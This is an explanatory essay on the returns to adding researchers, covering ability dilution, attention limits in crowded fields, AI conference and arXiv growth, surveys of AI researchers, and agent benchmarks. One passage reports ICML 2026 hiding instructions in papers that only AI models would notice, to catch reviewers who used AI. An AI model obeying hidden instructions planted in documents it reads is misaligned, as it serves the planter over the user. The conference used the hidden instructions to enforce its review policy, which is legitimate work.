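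### Does pay measure research ability?

The halving is an estimate of something nobody observed, and I would put more weight on its direction than on its size.

Nearly all of the fall is in general ability, which in the model is equally useful in every graduate job. If research depends more on research taste, which might have little to do with what makes someone a well-paid lawyer or manager, researchers' general ability could have fallen more than their ability to make discoveries.

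Pay can also become more unequal for reasons unrelated to ability. Ekerdt and Wu attribute the whole rise in pay inequality among graduates to selection, but pay also became somewhat more unequal among people without degrees, though by less than among graduates. Even if their assumption is badly wrong, average ability still falls substantially in the simplified model. It falls by 55% if selection caused all of the rise, 46% if it caused half and 36% if it caused a quarter.

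Estimates based on earnings could also understate the fall in average ability. Pay understated differences in output in the laboratories Shockley studied, and if it still does so by as much, ability varies more than pay suggests.

The trends are similar among researchers aged 35 or under, so they are not explained by older researchers earning more for past discoveries. Adjusting pay for sex, race and Hispanic origin gives an estimated fall in average ability of 52.5%, almost identical to the main estimate. Accounting for immigration makes more difference. For 1970 to 2021, the estimated fall is 37.6% if immigrants and people born in the United States are equally able on average, and 31.7% if every difference between the two groups' careers reflects ability. The second assumption implies that immigrants are 85% more able at research on average, which Ekerdt and Wu consider implausible.

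The model doesn't separate people by family income. It assumes that people who stayed out of college in 1960 had less to gain from it, but some were able people who couldn't afford to go. The more such people there were, the less college expansion diluted ability. The estimate also covers only changes in who does research. If better schooling made everyone more capable, today's researchers could be as able as those of 1960 in absolute terms.

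### The lognormal assumption and the stars

Using pay inequality to estimate how much ability fell depends on assuming that ability is lognormally distributed. If ability followed a Pareto distribution, widening college from the top 10.5% to the top 37% would lower average ability by 47% with α = 2 and by 57% with α = 1.5, much like the estimates above. But the variance of log ability above a cutoff would be the same wherever the cutoff was. College expansion would then leave the inequality of graduates' log pay unchanged, so we couldn't use the observed rise in inequality to infer how much ability had fallen. The data on movers don't solve this, since they concern the choice between research and other graduate jobs.

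Ekerdt and Wu chose the lognormal partly because the usual alternatives fix the strength of selection in advance. In those models, a 1% rise in a sector's pay for a given amount of ability always lowers its average ability by 1%.

Earnings data contain little information about stars, because surveys record the highest salaries only up to a limit and reach too few of the people who earn them. Like the idea production function, the model also counts only total ability, so it leaves out any effect a star has on other people's work. If progress depended only on stars, a fall in average ability would do no harm in itself, but headcount would be an even more misleading measure of growth in effective labour. For example, a field with ten times as many people but only twice as many stars would have only doubled its effective labour.

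### Evidence that doesn't use pay

The supplement compares scores on a US military aptitude test for two groups of Americans, one first surveyed in 1979 and the other in 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied scores than those in the earlier group. People in other occupations showed no such change. The test measures general ability, and the comparison includes engineers who do no research, but pay does not affect the scores.

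Patents also show a decline. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. Controlling for technology and number of coauthors barely changes this. Ekerdt and Wu warn that later inventors may have less experience, or may need more of it now that there is more to learn. Dropout could also explain part of the gap, because in any given year the inventors from earlier groups are those who kept patenting. If more able people have longer careers, as *Publish or Perish* found for biomedical scientists, the newest group will look worse even when the average ability of new inventors hasn't changed.

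The evidence closest to an experiment comes from Denmark, where a policy change in 2002 expanded doctoral places. Ekerdt and Wu report that *Tapping into Talent* (Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, 2020) linked this expansion to a substantial drop in the average IQ of doctoral students. The drop occurred at entry to research training, whereas in the American estimate almost all of the decline in average ability occurs at entry to college. The Danish result suggests that expanding a research field quickly can lower average ability even when the supply of graduates hasn't had time to change.

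IQ only roughly predicts who will do good research, and the expansion may still have brought in exceptional students, as in the earlier example of imperfect selection.

Akcigit, Pearce and Prato conclude that research subsidies achieve less than standard models predict, because the next people to enter research are less able than those already in it. They also conclude that education subsidies can make research subsidies work better.

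### Correcting the returns to research effort

The same error affects estimates of the returns to research effort, which compare how much a technology improved with how much effort went into it:

returns = ln(improvement in technology) ÷ ln(increase in research effort)

Suppose a field's cumulative headcount rises tenfold and its technology becomes ten times better. The returns computed from headcount are ln 10 ÷ ln 10, or 1. If average ability halved over the same period, effective labour rose only fivefold, and the returns are ln 10 ÷ ln 5, or 1.43. The headcount estimate was therefore too low by a factor of 1.43, and this factor would be the same however much the technology improved.

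| Average ability after a tenfold rise in headcount | Increase in effective labour | Corrected returns ÷ returns from headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by half | × 15 | 0.85 |
| Stays the same | × 10 | 1 |
| Falls by 29% | × 7.1 | 1.17 |
| Halves | × 5 | 1.43 |
| Falls by 68% | × 3.2 | 2.0 |

A given fall in average ability matters more when headcount has grown less. If a field doubles and loses a quarter of its average ability, effective labour rises by only 50%, and the correction is a factor of 1.7.

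The uncorrected figure, which is computed from headcount alone, correctly predicts the effect of the next tenfold rise in headcount if that rise dilutes ability as much as the last one did. Anyone using the corrected figure has to multiply future headcount by future average ability, or their forecast will be too optimistic. The correction matters when new labour won't be diluted, for instance when a company adds equally able copies of an AI system, as some models of AI progress assume.

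### What the correction would need for AI

Average ability in AI research could have risen or fallen. The field has grown quickly, which tends to bring in weaker people, but its pay and prestige have also risen, which may have attracted physicists and mathematicians who would once have gone elsewhere. If average ability rose, estimates based on headcount would be too high.

Pay is a worse guide to ability in AI than in the economy as a whole, because laboratories have bid salaries up and much of a researcher's income comes from shares whose value depends on the company. Adapting Ekerdt and Wu's method to AI would require data on individual pay, with shares valued at the time of the offer, that track people into and out of the field. It would also require a count of people who mainly do research, using the same definition every year, and data from several countries, since AI companies recruit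 worldwide.

Measuring ability before people enter the field would avoid the problem with using pay. Olympiad scores, university grades or admissions tests, grouped by the year each person started AI research, would show whether recent entrants are weaker than earlier ones. The comparison should include people who later left the field. Many of the weaker early entrants have already left, so excluding them would make the early entrants look stronger than they were.

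*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) infers how productive academic researchers believe they are from how much they would give up for more research inputs, and finds a very skewed distribution. An AI laboratory could similarly ask its researchers how much salary they would trade for more computing power. Asking each year's recruits would show whether later recruits were less confident in their own work, though confidence doesn't always reflect ability.

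## Whether large fields can find and use their best new work: publication data

A growing field can slow down even if its newcomers are as able as its existing researchers. The number of readers grows with the number of papers, but each person can still read only so many a year, so a good paper reaches a smaller share of the field.

A shortage of attention is easy to confuse with falling average ability, because both make progress lag behind headcount. Careful hiring would help with falling ability, but a shortage of attention requires better ways of sorting papers.

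### Citations in crowded fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers, published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects. They expected a very large number of new papers to slow the turnover of ideas, for two reasons. First, overloaded readers and reviewers judge a new paper by its relation to papers they already know, so authors build on famous work and avoid ideas that don't fit. Second, new ideas that arrive too quickly keep one another from spreading. Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile. If grains fall slowly, one can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall fast, many small slides interfere with one another and none spreads far.

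The citation data fit this account. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the field's citations and the least-cited half received 44%. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7% and the bottom half just over 20%.

The most-cited papers also changed rank less from year to year in large fields. Chu and Evans compared the order of each field's top 50 in consecutive years. The correlation was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

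A new paper in a large field was less likely to ever reach the most-cited 0.1% than one in a small field. Papers that did typically took nine years in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a field publishing 100,000. So a paper in a large field seems never to become famous unless it does so almost at once.

Chu and Evans also measured how disruptive papers were, meaning how far they replaced earlier work instead of adding to it:

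D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here, a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. The last column below shows the share of highly disruptive papers multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers published per year | Share with D above zero | Share highly disruptive | Number highly disruptive |
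|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

Larger fields produce more highly disruptive papers, but the extra papers are much less likely to be highly disruptive. Among a field's first 10,000 papers, one in 28 is highly disruptive, compared with one in 375 of the papers added as the field grows from 10,000 to 100,000.

That comparison is probably too pessimistic. In a large field, many papers cite the same well-known references, which raises c and pulls D towards zero regardless of a paper's merits. A larger c can't change the sign of D, so the share of papers with D above zero is a safer measure. By that measure, a field 100 times larger has about 27 times as many disruptive papers, rather than seven times as many.

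### Crowding, age or weaker authors

Weaker newcomers could produce some of the same patterns, for instance by citing famous papers they have barely read. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, tested this by following individual authors in electrical engineering. When the field was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about 2 percentage points more likely to go to the most-cited 0.1% of papers. The size of the field when an author entered it mattered far less than its size when they wrote the paper. A decline in newcomers' ability can't explain why established researchers changed what they cited, so this is the study's best evidence that crowding itself has an effect.

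The effect of crowding is harder to separate from that of age. Fields usually grow as they age, and an older field may have a stable list of famous papers because it has settled its basic questions. After allowing for calendar year and lasting differences between subjects, Chu and Evans found that a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation of the top 50 by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold increase would raise it by 0.18, well short of the rise from 0.25 to 0.74 in the simpler comparison. Much of the apparent effect of size therefore seems to come from age or differences between subjects.

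Citations are also not the same as progress. Chu and Evans acknowledge that the most-cited article in molecular biology has been the same one every year since 1982, and nobody would call that field stagnant. Scientists cite the article when they use the method it describes for measuring protein. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) considers whether such methods papers explain the results and concludes that they don't in physics, where the most-cited papers in one leading journal include work on the blue LED that helped win a Nobel Prize. But a field can progress quickly even if its researchers keep citing the same classics out of habit.

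### Is deep learning a counterexample?

AI is one of the ten largest subjects in the data, and its main approach changed while it was growing quickly. For years, most AI researchers paid little attention to neural networks. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered one in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and it had an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years, most of the field had switched to neural networks.

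A blog post about *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) treats deep learning and CRISPR gene editing as exceptions to the slowdown. A small laboratory can test a new tool itself, so the tool can spread even if leading researchers are sceptical. New theories lack this advantage. The Muon optimizer spread in a similar way, because anyone with the right chips could see within minutes that it made training faster.

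The rise of deep learning contradicts Chu and Evans less than it seems to. They found that the rare papers that become famous in large fields do so quickly, which is roughly what happened after 2012. AI was also a much smaller field then, so we can't tell from deep learning's success whether an unfamiliar idea would get as much attention today. The episode does suggest that a public test can partly replace readers' attention. An extra researcher whose idea improves a benchmark score has a good chance of being noticed, but one whose idea would show results only after years of work or in a very expensive training run may go unnoticed.

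### How fast the conferences have grown

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the three leading ones in machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,107 submissions to ICML in 2025, and Dudík's *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports over 24,000 a year later. NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR (2026) accepted 27.4% of 19,525 submissions.

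| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 21,921 | 1.0 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | 1.1 |
| ICML 2026 | over 24,000 | about 17,000 | 1.4 |

ICLR 2027 received about 60,000 submissions, more than ICLR had received in all earlier years combined, according to figures that the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) relayed. The 2026 conference had about four reviews per submission. If ICLR kept that ratio and the same number of reviewers, each reviewer would have to write about 13 reviews.

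Experienced reviewers are especially scarce. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people, mostly from its lists of the best past reviewers, to judge workshop proposals for its 2026 conference, and 353 agreed. In natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports that 38% of about 17,000 submissions in May came from authors with no available publication record.

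From October 2026, authors using that reviewing service must supply a qualified reviewer for each submission or enter it in a lottery for the remaining review capacity. This makes authors contribute reviewing in return for the reviews they receive, but newcomers are the least likely to know a qualified reviewer, so an outsider's exceptional paper may never be reviewed. The service plans to mentor people who don't yet qualify as reviewers, which could help if it happens quickly.

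### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014, two committees independently judged 166 papers and disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. In 2021, two committees judged 882 papers and disagreed on 23%. If the 2021 committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. In both years, each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

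Submissions to NeurIPS rose more than fivefold between the two tests, yet the disagreement did not increase. Growth up to 2021 therefore doesn't seem to have made reviewing less consistent, although neither test covers the much faster growth since then.

We can use the 2021 result to estimate how often good papers are rejected. Suppose a committee's score is the paper's quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. The disagreement seen in 2021 then implies a correlation of about 0.75 between score and quality. At that correlation, a committee would reject many good papers but few of the very best. The chance of acceptance would be 13% for the median paper, 63% for one at the 90th percentile, and 93% for one at the 99th.

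But two committees can agree on the wrong paper if reviewers share a preference for familiar ideas, as Chu and Evans would expect. If the correlation between a committee's score and a paper's eventual importance is 0.3, a paper at the 99th percentile of importance gets in 48% of the time and the median paper 22%. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later found that review scores correlated with citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones.

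Noise also attracts more submissions. ICML warns that this noise encourages authors to send in borderline papers and hope for lucky scores. If the errors are independent, a median paper with a 13% chance at each conference has a 42% chance of getting into at least one of four. Trying all four takes about sixteen reviews.

### What an extra researcher adds when attention is short

An extra good paper helps the field only if somebody finds it, and an extra weak paper takes reviewers' time away from better ones. The table shows how large these effects might be if submissions double while the number of papers a conference can accept stays fixed. It uses the estimate of 0.75 and follows papers at the 99th percentile of the original field. Where there are no new reviewers, each paper gets half as many reviews.

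| What happens | Chance that such a paper is accepted | Number of such papers accepted (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the expansion | 93% | 1 |
| New papers are as good as the old ones, and reviewers double too | 79% | 1.7 |
| New papers are as good as the old ones, with no new reviewers | 62% | 1.3 |
| New papers are all weak and all rejected, with no new reviewers | 82% | 0.9 |

Equally good newcomers who also review are worth about 70% of what a headcount would suggest, and those who don't review are worth about a third. In the last row, the newcomers' value is negative even though the committees correctly reject all of their papers, because the time spent rejecting them makes the other decisions less accurate. A researcher who submits three papers a year uses about twelve reviews but writes only four, so they would have to share authorship with several other reviewers to make up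 the difference.

These numbers overstate the loss in one respect, since real conferences have accepted more papers as submissions grew. But this leaves readers to do more of the sorting, and nobody can read all 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. American mathematicians may have faced a similar limit when the Soviet émigrés arrived.

AI could also review papers, which would supply some of the missing attention. In a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, Dudík found that allowing reviewers limited help from AI, instead of forbidding it, had almost no effect on scores or decisions. However, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using AI anyway, which blurred the difference between the groups. The conference also hid instructions in the papers, noticeable only to AI models, and caught some of these reviewers that way. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because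 the reviewers responsible for them had broken the ban (Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The rejections may have been necessary to protect trust in reviewing, but they removed papers for reasons unrelated to their quality.

### The limit on preprints

Most AI papers first appear on arXiv, a free server whose volunteer moderators screen papers without fully reviewing them. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that the time needed to write a paper used to limit how many one person could submit, but AI tools have weakened this limit. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support requests. The new rule is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

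Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years, while other categories roughly doubled, according to 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The moderators complained of papers with little content and of "salami papers", which split one study into several. Able researchers with AI tools can produce these too, so they don't necessarily come from weak newcomers. The number of papers can therefore grow faster than the number of researchers, and a forecaster who used paper counts to measure research effort would greatly overestimate its growth.

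Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, the first month under the limit. That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the rule, but there is no sign yet that it has slowed submissions. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so coauthors can take turns submitting.

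The rule is also a poor way to reduce the number of ordinary papers, because most people submit rarely and will never reach the limit. It mainly restricts the most prolific researchers. Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record, even though researchers with AI tools can get from a question to a result in days. Her objection is strongest for a star researcher with several good results in one month, but weaker for the field as a whole, because removing the limit would not give anyone more time to read.

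### Inside a laboratory

An AI laboratory can often test an idea instead of debating it. If a new employee proposes a change that makes training 5% faster, colleagues can run it a few times and measure the difference, regardless of what they think of the employee or which papers inspired the idea. A good idea from an ordinary researcher is therefore less likely to be overlooked there than among 60,000 paper submissions.

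This advantage is smaller for ideas that help only in very large training runs. Managers must choose among these ideas before testing them, and they may do no better than the researchers in the *TASTE* study, who agreed only slightly more often than chance. The extra researcher then competes for computing power instead of readers, and a large run of a weak proposal uses far more resources than four reviews of a weak paper.

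## What AI researchers estimate: surveys and thought experiments

People who work in AI laboratories see whose experiments succeed and whose ideas colleagues adopt, so they may know things about star researchers that papers and pay data don't show. A few groups have asked them for estimates. The estimates are large, and forecasters already use some of them, but the three main surveys had only 8, 12 and 5 respondents, who were guessing about hypothetical companies.

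### If everyone were as good as the best

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. For *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) surveyed eight friends between November 2024 and March 2025, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked, in their paraphrase, how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as the best person there, rather than as good as the median. They needed this estimate because AI systems doing research might all match a company's best researcher.

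The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing them. They published the median but not the individual answers, so we can't tell whether the respondents broadly agreed.

Later discussions often cite a second figure, a 2.5-fold speed-up from replacing the actual staff with an all-best staff. No survey respondent gave this figure. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated it by assuming that the actual company is halfway between the two imaginary ones in ratio terms, which makes the speed-up the square root of 6.25. Their 90% range for it is 1.25 to 5.

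If the assumption is right, the actual staff are also 2.5 times as fast as an all-median staff, so replacing everyone at a company with the median researcher would slow its progress by 60%. For this to be true, the best people would have to contribute a great deal. The table compares the assumption with the idea production function for a company of 1,000 people whose ability is lognormally distributed.

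| Staff | Speed under the halfway assumption | Speed if abilities add up, λ = 1 | Speed if abilities add up, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone as good as the median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The actual mix | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Everyone as good as the best | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

If researchers' abilities just add up, a few stars make the actual company barely faster than one staffed entirely by median researchers. For it to be 2.5 times as fast, the stars must also improve other people's work, for instance by choosing the experiments that everyone else runs. That is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. If the stars don't have this effect, the company gains more from adding stars, because replacing its actual staff with researchers who all match the best would speed it up 4.5 to 5.3 times.

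The respondents imagined different people who were all as good as the best. Copies of the best would share the same blind spots, and Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this loss of diversity would multiply a company's speed by between 0.28 and 0.95. At the bottom of that range, a company of copies would work at only 0.7 times the speed of the actual one (2.5 × 0.28 = 0.7).

For experiment selection alone, the median answer was 3.25 times. On a logarithmic scale, that is nearly two thirds of the full 6.25, so these respondents seem to think that taste separates the best researchers from the median more than everything else combined. They also seem to value taste more than computing power. In an informal Twitter poll that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite, 185 people estimated how much faster their own research would go with ten times the computing power, and the median answer was between 1.2 and 2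 times. But the poll reached a different group, many of whom probably do work that needs less computing power than frontier research.

### How taste rises towards the top

The AI Futures Project later surveyed 12 people about research taste, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats as including both choosing experiments and learning from them. The project used their answers to compare how fast taste rises per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with how fast it rises between the median and the top. The two rates were almost the same, with a median ratio of 1.01 if the researchers come from a population of 1,000 and 0.95 if the population is 100.

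A lognormal distribution predicts a ratio of 1, whereas a Pareto distribution would give about 1.3 for either population, whatever the value of α, because its gaps widen towards the top. So the respondents think the best researchers are far ahead, but no further than a lognormal distribution implies. Under a lognormal, if the top person in 1,000 has 3.25 times the median person's taste, someone at the 90th percentile has about 1.6 times.

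This is weak evidence about the real distribution. Twelve people's impressions can't reliably distinguish 1.0 from 1.3, and people may naturally imagine equal steps. The project's forecasting model nevertheless relies on assumptions about taste, and the project says many of its parameters are intuitive guesses.

### Nine hundred times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) examines the effect of adding research labor. In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies of every employee joined the company, each working 30 times as fast as a person. The mix of ability would stay the same, and computing power would keep growing at its usual rate.

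| Researcher | Speed-up for the next 3 to 5 years' worth of progress | Speed-up for 10 or more years' worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 to 3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | no estimate |
| 3 | no estimate | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 to 10 |

These five researchers weren't a random sample. The interviewers found them through their own contacts, and Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. Even if the sample had been random, we could say with about 94% confidence only that the median researcher's answer lies between the lowest and highest of the five, or from about 1.5 to 20.

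Nobody expected 900 times the labour to produce anything close to 900 times the progress. Most of the five said experiments would still take time and computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the typical answer at a fivefold speed-up. They double it to tenfold for software alone, because about half of current progress comes from more training compute, which the extra workers wouldn't speed up. A tenfold speed-up from 900 times the labour implies an exponent of about 0.34. If the same exponent held for small changes, the laboratory of 1,000 that hires 100 people would speed up by 3.3%. The first hundred hires could easily be worth more than that, since this exponent is an average over an expansion far larger than any company has tried. It also combines the effect of faster workers with the effect of more workers.

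Respondents to one survey think that 900 times the labour would make software progress about ten times as fast. Respondents to the other think that making median researchers as good as the best would make it about six times as fast. If both are right, Zuckerberg's preference for a small elite looks sensible, at least while computing power is scarce.

Forethought's interviewees disagreed about research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments. One thought that choosing experiments close to optimally "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", because many people are already good at it and noise in the results limits how much better anyone could be. Another thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law and that the scenario might produce more of the very valuable ones. If the first interviewee is right, an ordinary hire chooses experiments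 nearly as well as a top researcher.

The interviewees also estimated the speed-up from separate improvements. Their estimates for experiments without bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold, and for better-designed experiments from about 10% to fivefold. Multiplying the separate estimates together typically gives a 14-fold speed-up, almost three times the overall speed-up that the same people gave when asked directly. Some of these improvements overlap, so the estimates shouldn't simply be multiplied, but the gap still shows how much an answer can depend on how the interviewer divides up the question.

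### Three imagined companies

A thought experiment from May 2025 tries to get at the value of better and faster researchers indirectly, by asking how much a company would lose if its staff got worse. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine three companies with the same total computing power, 10 million chip-years:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
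|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | All at the median of a frontier AI company | Like a frontier AI company that has expanded rapidly | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers match the best humans and work 50 times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves in its week. They argue that if being slower, smaller and less able reduces a company's progress that much, being faster, larger and more able should increase it by a similar factor. So AutomatedCorp should achieve at least ten times as much as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times.

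The argument makes people's intuitions consistent with each other, but it measures nothing. It also changes time, numbers and quality all at once, so we can't read off what quality contributes. Greenblatt and Lifland chose the staff numbers so that headcount would matter about equally in both steps, which means a factor of about 3 each time (an exponent of 0.7 in the first step and 0.3 in the second). Suppose quality contributes another factor of 2.5, the figure Kokotajlo and Lifland assume. The tenfold guess then leaves only a factor of 1.3 for having 50 times as long to think, and the twentyfold guess leaves 2.5. Either time is worth surprisingly little, or the factors don't multiply, or the guesses are too low. (They did call the first one a minimum.)

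Greenblatt and Lifland themselves raise the most important objection here. SlowCorp loses all its best researchers, while its median researcher stays the same. AutomatedCorp's best researchers are no better than NormalCorp's, but all its other researchers are just as good as its best. If a company needs a handful of excellent researchers and gains little from having more, SlowCorp is much worse off than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp is only slightly better off. Epoch AI gives an example of this, in which additional researchers find the same insights as their colleagues.

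To restore the symmetry, AutomatedCorp's best researchers would have to exceed NormalCorp's by as much as NormalCorp's best exceed its median. Greenblatt and Lifland decided against this because the comparison is easier to understand if everyone stays within the human range. They also expect early automated research to look more like many researchers who match the best humans than a few superhuman ones. Those are fair reasons, but their choice means the thought experiment can't settle whether a company with many stars gains from more of them.

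Another objection, from a reader, is that intuitions about SlowCorp may mostly reflect the shock of a sudden change. Today's research methods suit today's ratio of chips to researchers, and SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp and one at AutomatedCorp. SlowCorp would do badly if someone created it tomorrow, but a field that had always worked with so few people would have automated much more of its work.

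Greenblatt and Lifland's best reply to doubts about symmetry is to imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than humans and whose researchers are only as good as our median ones. The aliens could run the same thought experiment and conclude that better researchers wouldn't help them much. They would be wrong if NormalCorp outperforms SlowCorp. Without direct evidence that returns diminish at exactly the human level, we have little reason to think the same conclusion would be right for us.

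### How many would have to quit

In *Vim vs. VSCode*, a page of forum comments, Coelho asks how many researchers would have to quit to halve frontier AI progress over the following year. In this thought experiment, someone who knows every researcher's record picks the best ones to quit, and the companies can immediately hire replacements.

One reply assumed a combined staff of about 25,000 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, doubling or nearly doubling current figures to allow for growth. The top 1% would be 250 people, and the writer thought losing the best 100 would probably be enough. The writer gave a 75% interval of 25 to 1,000, with most of the probability below 250, but said they had no relevant expertise. Another reply estimated the impact of a random researcher, which is a different question.

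Coelho suggested a calculation with about 10,000 researchers, 20% of whom contribute 80% of the progress. If contributions follow a Pareto distribution, this corresponds to an α of about 1.16. The table shows how many of the top contributors would have to leave to halve the flow of new ideas, both under this distribution and under a lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1.

| Distribution and λ | Nobody replaces them | Median researchers replace them |
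|---|---|---|
| Pareto (80/20), λ = 1 | 67 | 69 |
| Pareto (80/20), λ = 0.5 | about 1,260 | about 2,000 |
| Lognormal, λ = 1 | about 1,590 | about 3,000 |
| Lognormal, λ = 0.5 | about 3,700 | No number is enough |

The answer ranges from under 1% of the field to impossible, so the guess of 100 depends almost entirely on assumptions about the tail and duplication. The guess would be lower if the best people also direct everyone else's work, because their departure would make the remaining researchers less productive.

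The table also covers only new ideas, whereas Coelho asked about overall frontier progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that half of that progress comes from training compute. If they are right, and companies could keep adding chips without the people who left, the departures would halve overall progress only if they stopped algorithmic progress entirely.

### What the respondents could know

None of these respondents has seen a laboratory staffed entirely by median researchers or entirely by the best ones. They are judging from colleagues whose records differ widely, partly because of luck. Someone asked to picture the best researcher in the company will probably think of whoever had the biggest recent success. In the physics data, luck accounted for most of the variation between single papers. If AI research is similar, the 6.25 figure overstates what a company would gain by hiring only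 people with that researcher's underlying ability.

Respondents may also confuse speeding up a researcher's work with speeding up overall progress. The *AI 2027* survey included an optional question about how much AI was already speeding up algorithmic progress, and Lifland suspects from the answers that at least two people made this mistake. The same mistake would inflate their estimates of what better colleagues could do, because experiments take just as long when better researchers run them.

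Asking researchers how much talented researchers matter also introduces bias, since those who think of themselves as stars have a reason to give a high number and those who don't may prefer a low one.

A newer survey, METR (2026), asked technical workers how much more value they create with AI, separately from how much faster they finish their tasks. It deals with AI tools and doesn't compare researchers, but the distinction helps with wording such questions. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, yet add little value because the project barely needed one. The distinction matters even more for stars, whose advantage may lie in not building the dashboard. If a survey asks how much "faster" research would go, each respondent must decide whether better choices count.

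It would also help to ask about events that someone can later check. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Such a forecast could turn out to be wrong, whereas nobody will test a thought experiment about a company staffed entirely with its median researcher. A laboratory could similarly ask its research leads how much sooner a particular project would finish with two more ordinary hires, and then assign the hires by lottery to test the forecast.

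## Experiments that add AI agents as researchers

Experiments with AI agents can measure the effect of adding researchers separately from the effect of their ability. A developer can give a research problem to one copy of a model, then to ten copies, then to a hundred. Every copy has the same ability, so any extra progress comes from the larger number of copies. A laboratory that hires more people also changes its mix of ability, because it can't hire the same researcher twice. To measure the effect of ability, the developer can return to a single copy and replace it with a stronger model. The developer can also repeat the experiments from the same starting point to average out luck, which is rarely possible with human careers.

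Equally capable copies of a model still get different results because their outputs are partly random. Two copies may try different ideas, and the better of two attempts beats a single attempt on average.

### Repeated attempts against human experts

METR's benchmark RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2025) was an early comparison of AI agents with human experts. Agents built on models from 2024 and 61 human experts attempted seven machine-learning tasks, each with a numerical score. When a time budget covered several attempts, only the best counted. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

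Going from eight hours to 32 meant taking the best result from four experts instead of one, and from four times as many agent runs. This quadrupling of effort improved the experts' best score by nearly twice the factor that it improved the agents'. One likely reason is that four people differ in ability and training, while runs of one model differ only by chance. Cunningham and Shetty see the same pattern in RE-Bench as in their apple-picking model, with agents progressing quickly and then levelling off.

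The point at which people overtook agents in RE-Bench is long out of date. In METR's original measurements, the length of task that leading models could complete, measured by how long it takes people, doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

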